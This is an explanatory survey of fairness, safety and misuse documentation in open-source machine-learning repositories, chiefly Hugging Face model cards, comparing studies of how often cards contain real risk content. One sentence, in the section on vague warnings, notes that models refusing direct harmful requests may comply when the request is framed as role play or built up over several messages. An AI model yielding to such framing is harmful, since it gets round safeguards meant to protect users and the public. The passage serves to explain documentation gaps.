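# Fairness, safety, security and ethical-use provisions in open-source machine-learning repositories

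## What counts as a responsible-AI provision and where it sits in a repository

A machine-learning repository is a public folder that holds a project's code or model files, along with documentation and a record of changes. Most are hosted on GitHub or Hugging Face. Anyone can read and copy the contents, and can build on them within the terms of the licence.

Many repositories also contain *provisions*, meaning material intended to make the software fairer, safer, more secure or harder to misuse. Examples include a paragraph on the groups of people for whom a model works badly, code that blocks violent images, and a licence that forbids surveillance. Provisions matter more in open projects because publishers cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can add a filter later, but someone who releases a model for download has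 to put most of their measures against misuse in the repository from the start.

### Code on GitHub, weights on Hugging Face

GitHub mainly holds code, while Hugging Face mainly holds weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A model whose weights anyone can download is an *open-weight* model. Both sites run on git, the standard tool for tracking changes to files, and both display a document called the README on a repository's front page. GitHub is far larger, with more than 420 million repositories. Hugging Face passed two million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026).

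GitHub and Hugging Face differ in how people work together. On GitHub, a user who fixes a fault can send the fix to the project, and once the maintainers accept it, later users get it too. Ye and Zhou (2026), in *From OSS to Open Source AI*, compared about 1.4 million repositories from each site and found that this kind of collaboration is mostly missing for models. Code projects had over a hundred times as much interaction, and 98.91% of the people who contributed to models belonged either to the publishing organisation or to Hugging Face's own staff. This is not very surprising, because nobody can correct a model's few billion numbers the way a programmer corrects a faulty line of code. People who want a model to behave differently train their own version and publish it in a new repository, and a warning they add there rarely reaches the original.

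### From the first publisher to an application

Usually, an organisation first trains a base model, often at great expense. Other people then make derivative models from it. They may *fine-tune* it by training it further on a narrower set of examples, or publish an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights that changes how the base model behaves. They may also *merge* two or more models into one, or *quantise* a model by rounding its numbers so that it needs less memory. A developer then builds an application around one of these versions, and the application's users may never learn which model it runs on.

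*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps these family trees across 1.86 million Hugging Face models. One example, a Granite 3.1 language model from IBM, had eighteen direct derivatives: thirteen quantised copies and five fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had derivatives of their own, yet the whole tree contained 147 models over five generations.

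Other families are much bigger, though estimates of their size vary. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, or more than 200,000 models when it included every one tagged Qwen. Constellation Research reported that Hugging Face's figure had reached 151,448 by August, while Alibaba gave Fortune (2026) a figure above 300,000. The counts differ partly because the links between models depend on what uploaders declare. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes a field where the uploader names the parent model, and a derivative is hard to trace if its uploader skips that field.

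Provisions do not reliably carry over along this path. Someone who downloads only the weights does not get a filter that exists as separate code, and a written warning is lost unless the next person copies it. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's documentation is on average about twice as long as that of its direct descendant, and that about 30% of derivative models have documentation with wording such as "automatically generated". Many users also get their model from a repackager, which puts them at least one step away from whoever tested the original. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads of 851,000 models and found that three accounts that convert other people's models into more efficient formats received over 22% of recent downloads.

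### One repository, file by file

Suppose five volunteers build a chatbot, Leaflet, that answers questions about over-the-counter medicines. They fine-tune an open-weight model on patient information leaflets, put their code on GitHub and upload the weights to Hugging Face. Their main worry is that Leaflet will answer a parent's question about a small child with the adult dose.

*What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* (Hora, Montandon and Costa, 2026) measures how common each file is on GitHub. It uses a random sample of 10,000 repositories from projects that were active in 2026 and had at least 100 commits (saved changes) and 100 stars (users' bookmarks). The sample covers all kinds of software but leaves out the many small or abandoned projects, so its percentages are a baseline for well-kept projects in general.

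The volunteers use the **README** to explain what Leaflet does and how to install it. A paragraph on children's doses would reach the most readers there. Of the sampled repositories, 95.3% had a README.md file.

A **model card** describes a trained model's uses, data, tests and risks. On Hugging Face, the card is the README, with a block of labels at the top for details such as the licence and parent model. GitHub has no fixed place for model cards. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, found some cards in separate files and others inside the README, so searching only for separate files misses some of them.

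**Source code.** Leaflet's safety filter would be a few lines of code that check the question for signs of a child and, if they find any, replace the answer with advice to ask a pharmacist. The volunteers might also keep a script that computes a fairness metric, such as the difference in error rate between Spanish and English questions. If the difference is large, they could add Spanish leaflets to the training data, which would be a bias mitigation.

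**Tests** are small programs that run the software and check the result. The volunteers could store 200 questions about children and have GitHub run them all through Leaflet after every change. A folder named "tests" appeared in 35.5% of the sampled repositories and one named "test" in 30.0%. You can't tell from the folder name what the tests check, and in most software they will check ordinary function, such as whether a file loads.

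In **SECURITY.md**, the volunteers give a private address for reporting vulnerabilities, such as a bug that lets one visitor read another's questions. A wrong dose is a different kind of problem because it harms someone without any attacker. The file was present in 13.5% of the sample.

A repository's licence sets the terms on which others may copy and change the work. Most standard open-source licences permit any use, but behavioural-use licences forbid the uses they list. A file named exactly LICENSE appeared in 73.1% of repositories, and some others use a variant such as LICENSE.txt.

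**Agent configuration file.** Programmers increasingly give work to AI coding agents, which read standing instructions from files such as AGENTS.md (8.5% of the sample) or CLAUDE.md (9.0%). Leaflet's file could forbid agents from editing the dosing filter without a volunteer's approval, or from copying real users' questions into the tests.

The mere presence of any of these means little. Hora and colleagues point out that GitHub suggests a README and a licence to anyone who creates a repository, and that it can generate both, which may be why they are so common.

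### Where model cards came from

Of these files, the model card is the one researchers designed with fairness in mind. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper mostly by Google researchers that appeared at a conference in January 2019, proposed it after a run of failures in commercial systems. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that face recognition products failed to detect her face. People discovered such errors only once the products were in use, because the documentation, if there was any, contained very little about how well a model worked and for whom.

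Mitchell and colleagues proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections. The first three identify the model, state what it is for and list the factors, such as skin type or lighting, that may change how well it works. The next four name the metrics, describe the test data and the training data, and give the results. The last two cover ethical considerations and any remaining caveats and advice. Most importantly, developers were to break test results down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and gender together. In the paper's sample card for a smile detector, the share of mistakes among faces labelled as smiling was much higher for older men than for anyone else, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's value depends on the honesty of the person who writes it. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke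 and Maalej, 2025) criticises the original design for leaving "ethical considerations" vague and putting them near the end, which may help explain why published cards have so little detail on them.

Hugging Face made the model card its default document and wrote its own template, the *Annotated Model Card Template*. It has sections on uses, including out-of-scope use, and on "Bias, Risks, and Limitations", followed by recommendations, training details and evaluation. It defines a bias as a stereotype or a difference in performance for some group, a risk as a socially relevant problem that the model might cause, and a limitation as a likely technical failure that users can work around. An optional part covers tests for child safety, non-consensual sexual imagery and violence.

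The template assumes three roles: a developer, a project organiser, and a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer or ethicist who can analyse how technology and society affect each other. One person may fill all three, as is normal for a hobbyist. Users told Hugging Face that the section on bias, risks and limitations was the most challenging to write and took the longest. Hugging Face's course page *Building a model card* describes cards as "not a requirement when publishing models".

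### Who shares these platforms

IBM's Granite and the volunteer project Leaflet appear on the same site in the same format, although their makers have very different resources. *Company releases* come from paid teams that can call on lawyers and testers. *Research code* accompanies a scientific paper, and its authors may have little reason to maintain it once the paper is out. Such code is common in machine learning, which accounted for three quarters of the paper-citing repositories in the sample used for *GitHub Repositories with Links to Academic Papers* (2020). *Volunteer libraries* are tools that other programmers install and rely on, often with rules for contributors and regular releases. *Individuals' derivative models* range from careful medical fine-tunes to experiments done in an evening. The site also hosts *coursework*, since Hugging Face's own course teaches students to publish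 there. Some datasets try to sort projects in advance, such as *NICHE* (2023), which separates "engineered" machine-learning projects in Python from the rest.

Individuals accounted for 38.7% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, slightly more than companies at 37.0%, according to data from Longpre and colleagues. Online communities accounted for 9.6%, universities for 9.2% and non-profits for 5.4%. Up to 2022, companies had accounted for 69.2%.

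A study's results depend a good deal on whether it counts repositories or downloads. About half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 total downloads, while 2,875 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. A percentage of all repositories therefore mostly describes projects that hardly anyone uses. Limiting the count to the most popular models shows what people do use but leaves out most publishers.

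### A five-step scale

Two projects' risk sections can differ greatly in value. Sorting provisions into five steps shows the difference. The examples all concern Leaflet and the child's dose.

| Step | Meaning | Leaflet's version |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing on the risk | The README covers installation and speed only. |
| Placeholder | Template text that nobody filled in | "Bias, Risks, and Limitations: More information needed." |
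| Generic disclaimer | A warning equally true of almost any model or program | "This model can make mistakes. Use it at your own risk." |
| Specific provision | A statement about this model that a reader can check or act on | "The model gave an adult dose in 31 of 200 test questions about children under twelve. Do not use it for children." |
| Enforced provision | Something that runs or blocks | A filter withholds the dose when a question mentions a child, and a failed test stops the release. |

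Uploaders can easily create placeholders by accident. Hugging Face offers a button that fills the README with the card template, placeholders included, and an uploader who clicks it without then editing the text is left with a risk heading and no information under it.

Keyword searches are bad at distinguishing generic disclaimers from specific provisions, so someone has to read the text. When Gao and colleagues searched documents for ethics-related terms, the two worst were "disclaimer" and "private". On many Hugging Face cards, "disclaimer" introduced a note that Hugging Face's staff, not the model's developers, had written the card. "Private" appeared in phrases like "private dataset". Dropping both words removed 46 false hits from their sample and lost one real hit. They also found the same ethics passage, word for word, in many projects. Copied text is hard to place on the scale from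 generic to specific, because a test result can be specific and true for the parent model but wrong for a fine-tune that behaves differently.

A project can also be at different steps for different risks. For example, Leaflet might have a working filter for children's doses but no mention of how badly it handles Spanish.

The scale sorts evidence about what publishers provided, but it does not prove that a provision had any effect. The warning about 31 wrong answers protects nobody if the developer of a pharmacy app downloads a quantised copy and never opens the original card. The filter may search only for the word "child" and miss "my six-year-old". Even access gates, which make people request permission before they can download a model, vary in how well they restrict access. Ye and Zhou used a script to request access to 18,489 restricted models they found while collecting their data,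 and gained access to 1,245.

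## How many model cards say anything about risk

In mid-2024, about 2% of the model cards on Hugging Face contained any information about risk. Two research groups arrived at roughly that figure from data collected a month apart. Other published figures are higher, ranging from 14% to 75%, mainly because the researchers counted something else, such as section headings with no real text under them, or looked only at popular models.

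### From 765,973 repositories to 2,672 texts

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) gives the more detailed of the two counts. The researchers started with a July 2024 snapshot of 765,973 model repositories on Hugging Face and narrowed it down in four steps.

| What remained | Number | Share of the row above | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repositories | 765,973 | | |
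| With a model card | 461,181 | 60.2% | 100% |
| With a risk-related section | 64,116 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| With actual risk content | 9,668 | 15.1% | 2.1% |
| With unique risk text | 2,672 | 27.6% | 0.6% |

The first step removed the 40% of repositories that had no card at all.

Rao and colleagues then used regular expressions, search patterns that can match several forms of a word, to look for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse, responsibility or safety. About one card in seven had such a section. The search can miss warnings that appear elsewhere, as it might if Leaflet's volunteers put theirs about children's doses in the middle of the installation instructions. Section names also vary widely. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards, including 97 for information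 about how to use the model. The search can also count sections that don't discuss risk, since one called "Limitations" may only give the longest text that the model accepts.

The third step, placeholder removal, took out 85% of the sections that the search had found. Of the 64,116 cards with a risk section, 54,448 had no substantive information in that section, and 52,983 of those had only the unfilled template. Most of the other 1,465 cards without substantive information referred readers to another card for the risks. Counting those as empty is a little harsh, because a quantised copy may link to an original model whose card has a good risk section.

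That left 9,668 cards, or 2.1% of the total. Rao and colleagues prompted OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to extract the individual risk statements, and its output agreed with human annotators on 90% of a 50-card sample. The cards contained 37,401 statements, counting repeats, or just under four per card. Even very general statements counted, including one that reads, in full, "makes mistakes". On the five-step scale, the 2.1% therefore covers generic disclaimers as well as specific provisions, so the share of cards with something a reader could check must be smaller.

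Finally, Rao and colleagues removed duplicates. Where several cards had identical risk text, they kept only the one with the most downloads, which left 2,672 cards. They also report that 96% of the 64,116 risk sections were exact duplicates, but that figure includes 52,983 copies of the blank template. Among the cards with real content, this step removed 72%.

Whether copies should count depends on the question. A quantised model usually has much the same weaknesses as its parent, so an uploader who copies the parent's warning helps readers. The better count of cards that offer any information on risk is therefore 9,668. The figure of 2,672 is closer to the number of times someone wrote original text about a model's risks. Even that is somewhat too high, because many risk sections were slightly edited versions of one another, which exact matching does not catch.

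### The same 2%, with a different denominator

*Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025; OSS stands for open-source software) found that 2.2% of deployable models on Hugging Face had cards with a completed section on risks and limitations, and 15.9% had one on evaluation results. The researchers collected their data on 15 June 2024, when Hugging Face had 700,072 model repositories. They excluded gated repositories, whose files they could not read, and counted a model as deployable if it had at least one of seven signs that it was ready to use, such as a task label or a "Use this model" button on its page. They checked the cards of the remaining 456,545 models with a scanner, built by Hugging Face's ethics team, that detects whether particular sections have been filled in.

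Chakraborti and colleagues' 2.2% is close to Rao and colleagues' 2.1%, and the denominators are almost the same size, but this is partly a coincidence because the two studies counted different things. Rao and colleagues divided by 461,181 cards, which leaves out repositories without one. Chakraborti and colleagues divided by 456,545 models and counted those without a card as undocumented. Dividing by all repositories would have lowered Rao and colleagues' rate to 1.3%. Chakraborti and colleagues' rate would have been above 2.2% if they had divided by cards alone, but they do not report the number of cards needed to calculate it.

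The numerators are easier to compare. Chakraborti and colleagues' percentage implies about 10,000 models with risk documentation, against 9,668 for Rao and colleagues. The groups used different tools and definitions, and one excluded a third of the platform at the outset, yet their counts are close. This is decent evidence that roughly 10,000 Hugging Face models had any risk content in mid-2024.

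Both groups had to decide what to treat as a placeholder, which is difficult. Chakraborti and colleagues list the phrases they screened out, including "More information needed" and a sentence from Hugging Face's template advising that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model". That sentence reads like a generic disclaimer and contains three of the words a researcher would naturally search for, but it was on the card before the uploader typed anything. Some software adds the template automatically, such as AutoTrain, Hugging Face's tool for training models with little or no programming.

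Chakraborti and colleagues also found higher rates when they narrowed the sample. Among 7,092 deployable models with public training data and a known size, 7.9% had risk documentation and 23.2% had evaluation results. (The paper's abstract gives the sample as 7,902, apparently with two digits swapped.) Of the 789 models in this group that had entered the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, 8.7% documented risks. Publishers who release their training data are already more open than most, so it makes sense that they also write more about risk. Quoting 7.9% as the rate for Hugging Face in general would overstate that rate more than threefold.

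### Why the 2022 figure was so much higher

The best-known survey of model cards gives a very different picture. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied all 32,111 cards on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 and found a limitations section in 17.4% of them. Training sections were by far the most common, at 74.3%. Evaluation sections appeared in 15.4% of cards and environmental impact sections in 2.0%, and most of the latter were the work of automated tools. At that time 42.8% of the platform's 74,970 repositories had a card. (The main text of the paper has 44.2%, but 32,111 divided by 74,970 is 42.8%, which is also the number in one of its figures.)

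Part of the gap between 17.4% and 2% comes from method. Liang and colleagues sorted sections by looking for keywords in titles and text, and they describe no step for removing placeholders. Chakraborti and colleagues point to this in a footnote. After removing placeholder text, they found a much lower rate of risk documentation, even when they switched their denominator to cards to make the comparison fair.

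Placeholders may not explain the whole difference, however. When Rao and colleagues applied their own method to the same 2022 snapshot, they found that only 367 of the cards with a risk section had no risk information, far too few to bring 17% down to 2%.

The paper's 2022 figures are inconsistent. The methods section and summary table list 5,546 cards with a risk section, or 17.3% of the 32,111 total. The results section lists 4,546, then subtracts the 367 with empty risk sections to get 4,179. The first number is probably correct, because it matches the reported percentage, while 4,546 would be only 14.2% of the total. If so, 5,179 cards, or 16.1%, had real content in their risk sections. If 4,546 is correct, the share was 13.0%.

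| Share of all cards (from Rao and colleagues' counts) | October 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-related section | 17.3% | 13.9% |
| Actual risk content | 13.0% or 16.1% | 2.1% |
| Unique risk text | 1.0% | 0.6% |

The share of model cards with actual content in their risk sections fell by more than four fifths. Rao and colleagues describe the change as a fall from 17% to 14% in cards with completed risk sections, but this understates it because most of the sections in the 14% were blank templates.

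The bottom row suggests a milder decline and may be the most reliable of the three. In 2022, between four and five thousand cards with risk content shared only 322 different texts, so each text appeared on 13 to 16 cards on average. By 2024 the average was under four. The 2022 rate therefore does not show that one publisher in six had thought about what their model might do wrong. Template wording that slipped past Rao and colleagues' filter would also produce this repetition, so Chakraborti and colleagues' explanation may apply to more of the 2022 cards than the 367 would suggest. Unique text is less sensitive to this problem, since a template adds only one text however many cards it appears on.

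From 2022 to 2024, the number of model cards with risk content roughly doubled, and the number of different texts grew about eightfold. But the total number of cards grew more than fourteenfold, and most of the new ones had nothing on risk.

Much of that growth probably came from software that creates cards automatically. Laufer and colleagues' finding that about 30% of derivative models have wording such as "automatically generated" is consistent with this. The decline had also begun before the 2022 snapshot. After adjusting for the type of model, Liang and colleagues estimated that the share of cards with a limitations section fell by about 0.28 percentage points a week, while the share with a training section rose. Evaluation was reported about as often in both periods, in 15.4% of cards in 2022 and for 15.9% of deployable models in 2024. One likely reason is that a training program can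 add a model's test score to the card automatically, but it cannot determine whom the model might harm and can only leave a blank for someone to fill in.

*When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Pepe and colleagues of 159,000 Hugging Face models, 18% of which included information on bias. That is close to the 17% of cards that had a risk-related section in 2022 and far above the 2% with actual content in 2024. Without knowing how the analysis treated templates and copied text, it is hard to say which figure is the better comparison.

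### Popular models have fuller cards

Liang and colleagues' survey shows most clearly how much the results depend on which model cards are sampled, because it applied the same method to three groups. Limitations sections appeared in 17.4% of all cards, 22.1% of cards for the 1,000 most downloaded models, and 39.0% of cards for the top 100.

The limitations sections in the top 100 models' cards also covered more. Of all limitations sections, 30.1% discussed problems with the training data and 27.2% discussed problems with the model, compared with 51.4% and 54.0% in the top 100. The biggest difference was in disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is not a tool for clinical diagnosis, which appeared in 11.6% of all sections and 89.2% of those in the top 100. The top-100 percentages are based on only about 40 cards, but they suggest that popular models' cards are better partly because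 they say more about the model and partly because their publishers are more careful to limit their own responsibility.

More recent studies of small or popular samples give higher rates again. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 cards for models of various types and sizes. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias and fairness. They graded each topic as "detailed", "mentioned only" or "absent", and found that cards often mentioned safety and bias but rarely described them in depth. A card that says only that a model "may be biased" would count towards the 60%. Mamirov and colleagues do not describe choosing the cards at random, so their percentages can't be extended to the rest of Hugging Face.

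Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of 18 popular model cards. These cards came from a heavily filtered set, so the two-thirds share may not hold for model cards in general. Wu and colleagues began with 2,669,509 repositories in February 2026 and removed models less than about six months old, those smaller than 300 mebibytes (roughly 315 megabytes) and those with fewer than two likes. The rule about likes alone cut the number from 967,002 to 66,909. They ranked the remaining models by downloads and again by likes, counted the top tenth of each ranking as popular, and sampled ten cards from each group. Two cards were in both samples, which left 18.

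Each list of popular models covers about 0.25% of the platform. The sample of cards is also small, so a standard 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 18 runs from about 44% to 84%. A section on intended use was enough for a card to count, even if the section contained no warning. These limits are not faults in the study, because Wu and colleagues wanted to know what popular models have in common and read the 18 cards only to help interpret their main results.

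The highest rate comes from a study of the most popular models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 of the 500 (75.2%) had a card with fields specifically about safety.

The numbers were lower when Chae and colleagues searched for particular kinds of risk. They found keywords for harmful bias in the documentation of 183 models (36.6%), for information security in 288, and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in 256. One matching keyword was enough for a model to count. Some of the keywords for the last category probably also match ordinary technical text, since it seems unlikely that more publishers had considered whether their model could help someone build a weapon than whether it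 was biased. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of broad disclaimers, with no account of how anyone tested the model or what problems the tests found.

A sample of the top 500 is close to useless for judging how open-source developers in general deal with risk. The 2% rate is better for that purpose, although it gives an abandoned student experiment the same weight as a model that millions of people use.

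### Counting downloads instead of models

One way to account for popularity without excluding less popular models is to weight each model by its downloads. This gives the share of downloads that go to models with risk content, rather than the share of models that have it.

Suppose a platform has ten models. One has a risk section and 9,100 downloads, and the other nine have no risk section and 100 downloads each. Then 10% of the models have a risk section, but they account for 91% of downloads. The share of models describes publishers, while the share of downloads is closer to what users encounter.

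None of these studies reports a download-weighted rate for risk content, although Liang and colleagues calculated one for cards overall. In 2022, 42.8% of models had a card, but those models received 90.5% of all downloads. A weighted rate for risk content would almost certainly be well above 2%, since the most downloaded models are more likely to have a limitations section and a few thousand models account for about half of all downloads. The exact rate is unknown, and a handful of very popular models with blank risk sections could lower it substantially.

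The very top models would not necessarily do well either. Among the 500 models they studied, Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between the number of downloads and the number of safety-related keywords. This doesn't contradict Liang and colleagues, who compared the top of the ranking with everything below it. Popular models as a group seem to have fuller documentation than obscure ones, but further popularity seems to make little difference once a model is in the top few hundred.

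Weighting by downloads also has problems. Wu and colleagues note that downloads include automatic requests from scripts and applications, so a badly configured program that fetches the same model every hour looks like many users. Downloads can also understate a model's reach. If the developer of a pharmacy app downloads Leaflet once and 50,000 customers then use the app, Hugging Face records one download. And a weighted rate would show only how often risk information was available to the person or program that fetched a model, not whether anyone read it.

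### No full count since 2024

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted risk content across all of Hugging Face. The two closest studies each lack something needed for such a count.

In 2025, Laufer and colleagues collected every card then on the platform and found that 67% of models had one, up from 60% in Rao and colleagues' snapshot. The median card was 238 words long. They could have used the cards to count risk sections, but they were studying how documentation changes from parent to derivative, so they measured length and automatic wording instead.

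In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured risk documentation for only part of the platform. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model and what is known about it, including its licence, training data and limitations. They started with records of 2,942,466 public models and used an existing open-source tool to generate these lists for the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. Of the lists, 16.7% included technical limitations and 9.8% included a safety-risk assessment.

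The cut-off at 100 downloads excluded about 97% of models, the ones least likely to have much documentation, so these figures do not show a rise from 2% to 10% or 17% in two years. The tool also has to sort free text into fixed fields, which is difficult when publishers use many different section names. It could miss a warning in an unusual place or count a stock sentence from a template as a limitation. A fair comparison would need the 2024 rate for models with more than 100 downloads, which neither Rao and colleagues nor Chakraborti and colleagues report.

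The 2% rate is therefore the best available for the whole platform, but it is getting old. Hugging Face had almost four times as many models in Erfan and colleagues' data as in Rao and colleagues', so most of the models now on the site were added after anyone last checked. The true rate today could be lower, if automatic card creation has continued to spread, or higher, if publishers have started to fill in their templates. A researcher could find out without much difficulty by running the same section search, placeholder filter and duplicate check on Laufer and colleagues' public dataset, which has more than 1.2 million cards from 2025.

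## What the risk statements contain

Most of the warnings in model cards are about bias or wrong output. Many could apply to almost any model, and few come with test results. Misuse and privacy get much less space. Some researchers conclude that developers overlook these two risks, but the evidence for that is weaker than it first appears.

### A close reading of 265 documents

Gao and colleagues looked at the wording most closely. They filtered 2,347 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face using ethics-related keywords, which left 265 relevant documents (11%), and grouped the passages on ethics into six themes.

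The three largest themes were behavioural risks, use cases and risk mitigation. Behavioural risks are ways the model itself may go wrong, such as producing insults or working badly for one group of people. Use cases cover what the model is and isn't for, and mitigation covers what the developers did about a risk or advise others to do. Some other topics were rare; for example, only 15 model cards reported a carbon footprint, according to Puhlfürß and colleagues' summary of the study.

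### Vague and specific warnings

The 37,401 risk statements that Rao and colleagues extracted from Hugging Face cards vary widely in how informative they are. Some are vague. One developer wrote that a model "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models", and another that a model "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly", which is true of many products. Other developers described specific problems. One warned of "biases toward anime female characters", and others reported that a model had trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with the visual flaws that JPEG compression leaves in an image, or with recognising fear as opposed to other emotions.

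A specific warning lets readers work out whether the problem affects them. For example, a 128-token limit matters to someone classifying legal contracts but not to someone classifying tweets.

Even a specific warning usually lacks a measurement. The broad disclaimers that Chae and colleagues criticised, such as "may generate harmful content", also don't identify the kinds of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. A model may refuse a dangerous request made directly, but comply when the user presents it as role play or works up to it over several messages. A developer who knows only that harmful output is possible can't tell which of these situations to guard against.

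For comparison, suppose the volunteers behind Leaflet, the imaginary medicines chatbot, tested it on 800 questions and published the number of wrong doses:

| Patient | Questions in English | Questions in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4 of 200 | 9 of 200 |
| Child under twelve | 31 of 200 | 58 of 200 |

Mitchell and colleagues had this kind of breakdown in mind when they proposed model cards. It shows that children's doses are the main problem, especially in Spanish. A clinic with many Spanish-speaking parents would know not to use Leaflet, and anyone who fine-tuned it could rerun the same questions to see whether the errors had gone down. Readers can also see that the gap between 4 and 9 wrong answers for adults could easily be chance, while the gap between 31 and 58 for children almost certainly isn't.

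Such tables are rare, but some developers report on testing. The card for CTRL, a text generator from Salesforce, described how the company tested the model for harmful output. It was the only one of ten cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues read to report an audit.

In Chae and colleagues' sample of 500 popular models, the amount of safety wording on a model's card depended mostly on who had published the model. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety-related keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. When the researchers compared the full text of the cards by computer, the cards fell into several groups that largely matched the developers. The amount of safety wording is therefore a poor guide to how risky a model is, and a long risk section may reflect a company's standard wording more than any particular concern about the model.

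Chae and colleagues also point out that cards rarely disclose in any standard way whether a model was trained partly on text that another model wrote, or had its answers graded by another model. Developers often use these methods, and the new model can pick up the older one's habits, including what it refuses to discuss. Without this disclosure, a developer who finds an odd refusal can't tell where it came from.

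### Advice to the next developer

Many cards also advise developers who build on the model, and this advice can be vague or specific too. "Use this model responsibly" is vague, while "Block any answer that contains a dose if the question mentions a child" would be specific enough to implement in code.

Rao and colleagues found many warnings against using models for important decisions without human oversight or further testing. One was that a model "should not be used as a substitute for professional legal advice". Such warnings are more useful than "makes mistakes" because they identify a situation to avoid. But a law firm couldn't learn from this one what sort of legal question the model gets wrong, or what would make it safe enough to use as an aid.

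Much of the advice therefore leaves testing to someone else. Publishers have recently treated legal compliance in a similar way. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched about 4.2 million Hugging Face cards, covering models, datasets and demonstration apps, for references to the European Union's AI Act. The search matched 2,000 cards, some of them false hits, including repositories for the Arosi language, whose standard code is "aia". Publishers who did refer to the Act wrote mostly about who was responsible for complying with it, sometimes assigning that responsibility to users, and much less about how anyone had complied or could comply.

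Publishers can reasonably leave some testing to the next developer, who knows what the application is for. But that developer may not know what data the model was trained on or which tests the publisher already ran. Advice to "test before use" is more helpful when the publisher includes its own test questions.

### Which risks developers name

Rao and colleagues sorted the statements into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. They had GPT-4o classify each statement three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. The results matched human annotators' labels 84% of the time on a sample of 50 statements.

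Discrimination and toxicity accounted for 44% of the statements. This category includes stereotypes, offensive output and models that work less well for some groups. Another 37% concerned model failures and limitations, nearly all of them about a lack of ability or reliability. The remaining five categories made up less than a fifth.

These percentages depend partly on the choice of categories. Rao and colleagues also tried a set of categories from Google DeepMind that has none for a model failing at its task. Many such failures ended up under "representation and toxicity", which rose to 62%. That figure therefore includes many task failures as well as offensive output and stereotypes.

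Rao and colleagues also compared cards from 2022 and 2024. The share of risks about misuse rose fourfold, and the share about privacy and security rose sixfold. Both increases started from very small counts, since the 2022 data contained only 474 distinct risks. Misuse made up 4% of the total in 2024, so a fourfold rise implies about 1% in 2022, or roughly five risks. Privacy and security accounted for two or three. The share of bias-related risks more than doubled, and that increase is based on much larger numbers.

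### Comparison with researchers and real incidents

Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' statements with the MIT repository, which they used as a record of what researchers worry about, and with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or failed. People submit reports, usually from the news, and volunteer editors review them. The database had 869 incidents in January 2025.

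| Kind of risk | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxicity and model failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

(The top row combines two categories. Rao and colleagues give no figures for researchers there, so the 40% is what remains after subtracting the other rows.)

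Developers' two main concerns, bias and errors, accounted for about half of the recorded incidents. Discrimination and toxicity made up 27%, and model failures made up 24%. In one discrimination case, the first woman in Google's image results for "CEO" was a Barbie doll, which appeared after eleven rows of men. In one model failure, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers.

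The largest gap is in malicious use, which made up 22% of incidents but only 4% of developers' statements. Most of these incidents involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, such as deepfake videos used to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Rao and colleagues call this gap a "blind spot" and extend the criticism to researchers. That seems unfair to the researchers, since malicious use made up 17% of the risks they listed, not far below 22%. Part of that difference may arise because people sorted the researchers' risks, while GPT-4o sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tried GPT-4o on the researchers' list, it put 32 risks under malicious use that the human coders had put elsewhere.

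### Do developers overlook misuse?

The gap for developers is too large to explain away like this, but it still doesn't show that they fail to think about misuse.

One problem is that the incident database depends on what journalists cover. A deepfake scam is easy to report because it has a clear victim and culprit, and often a video. A speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with one accent may inconvenience thousands of people every day without being reported. Misuse would then make up a larger share of the database than of actual harm. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that media coverage may bias the data.

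The database also covers incidents from across the AI industry, including those involving robots and commercial products that can't be downloaded, while a model card describes a single model. Many models on Hugging Face are of little use to a criminal. The developer of a tool for sorting customer reviews, for example, has good reason to discuss accuracy but no obvious reason to discuss deepfakes. It would be fairer to compare incidents involving fake videos with the cards of models that can make such videos.

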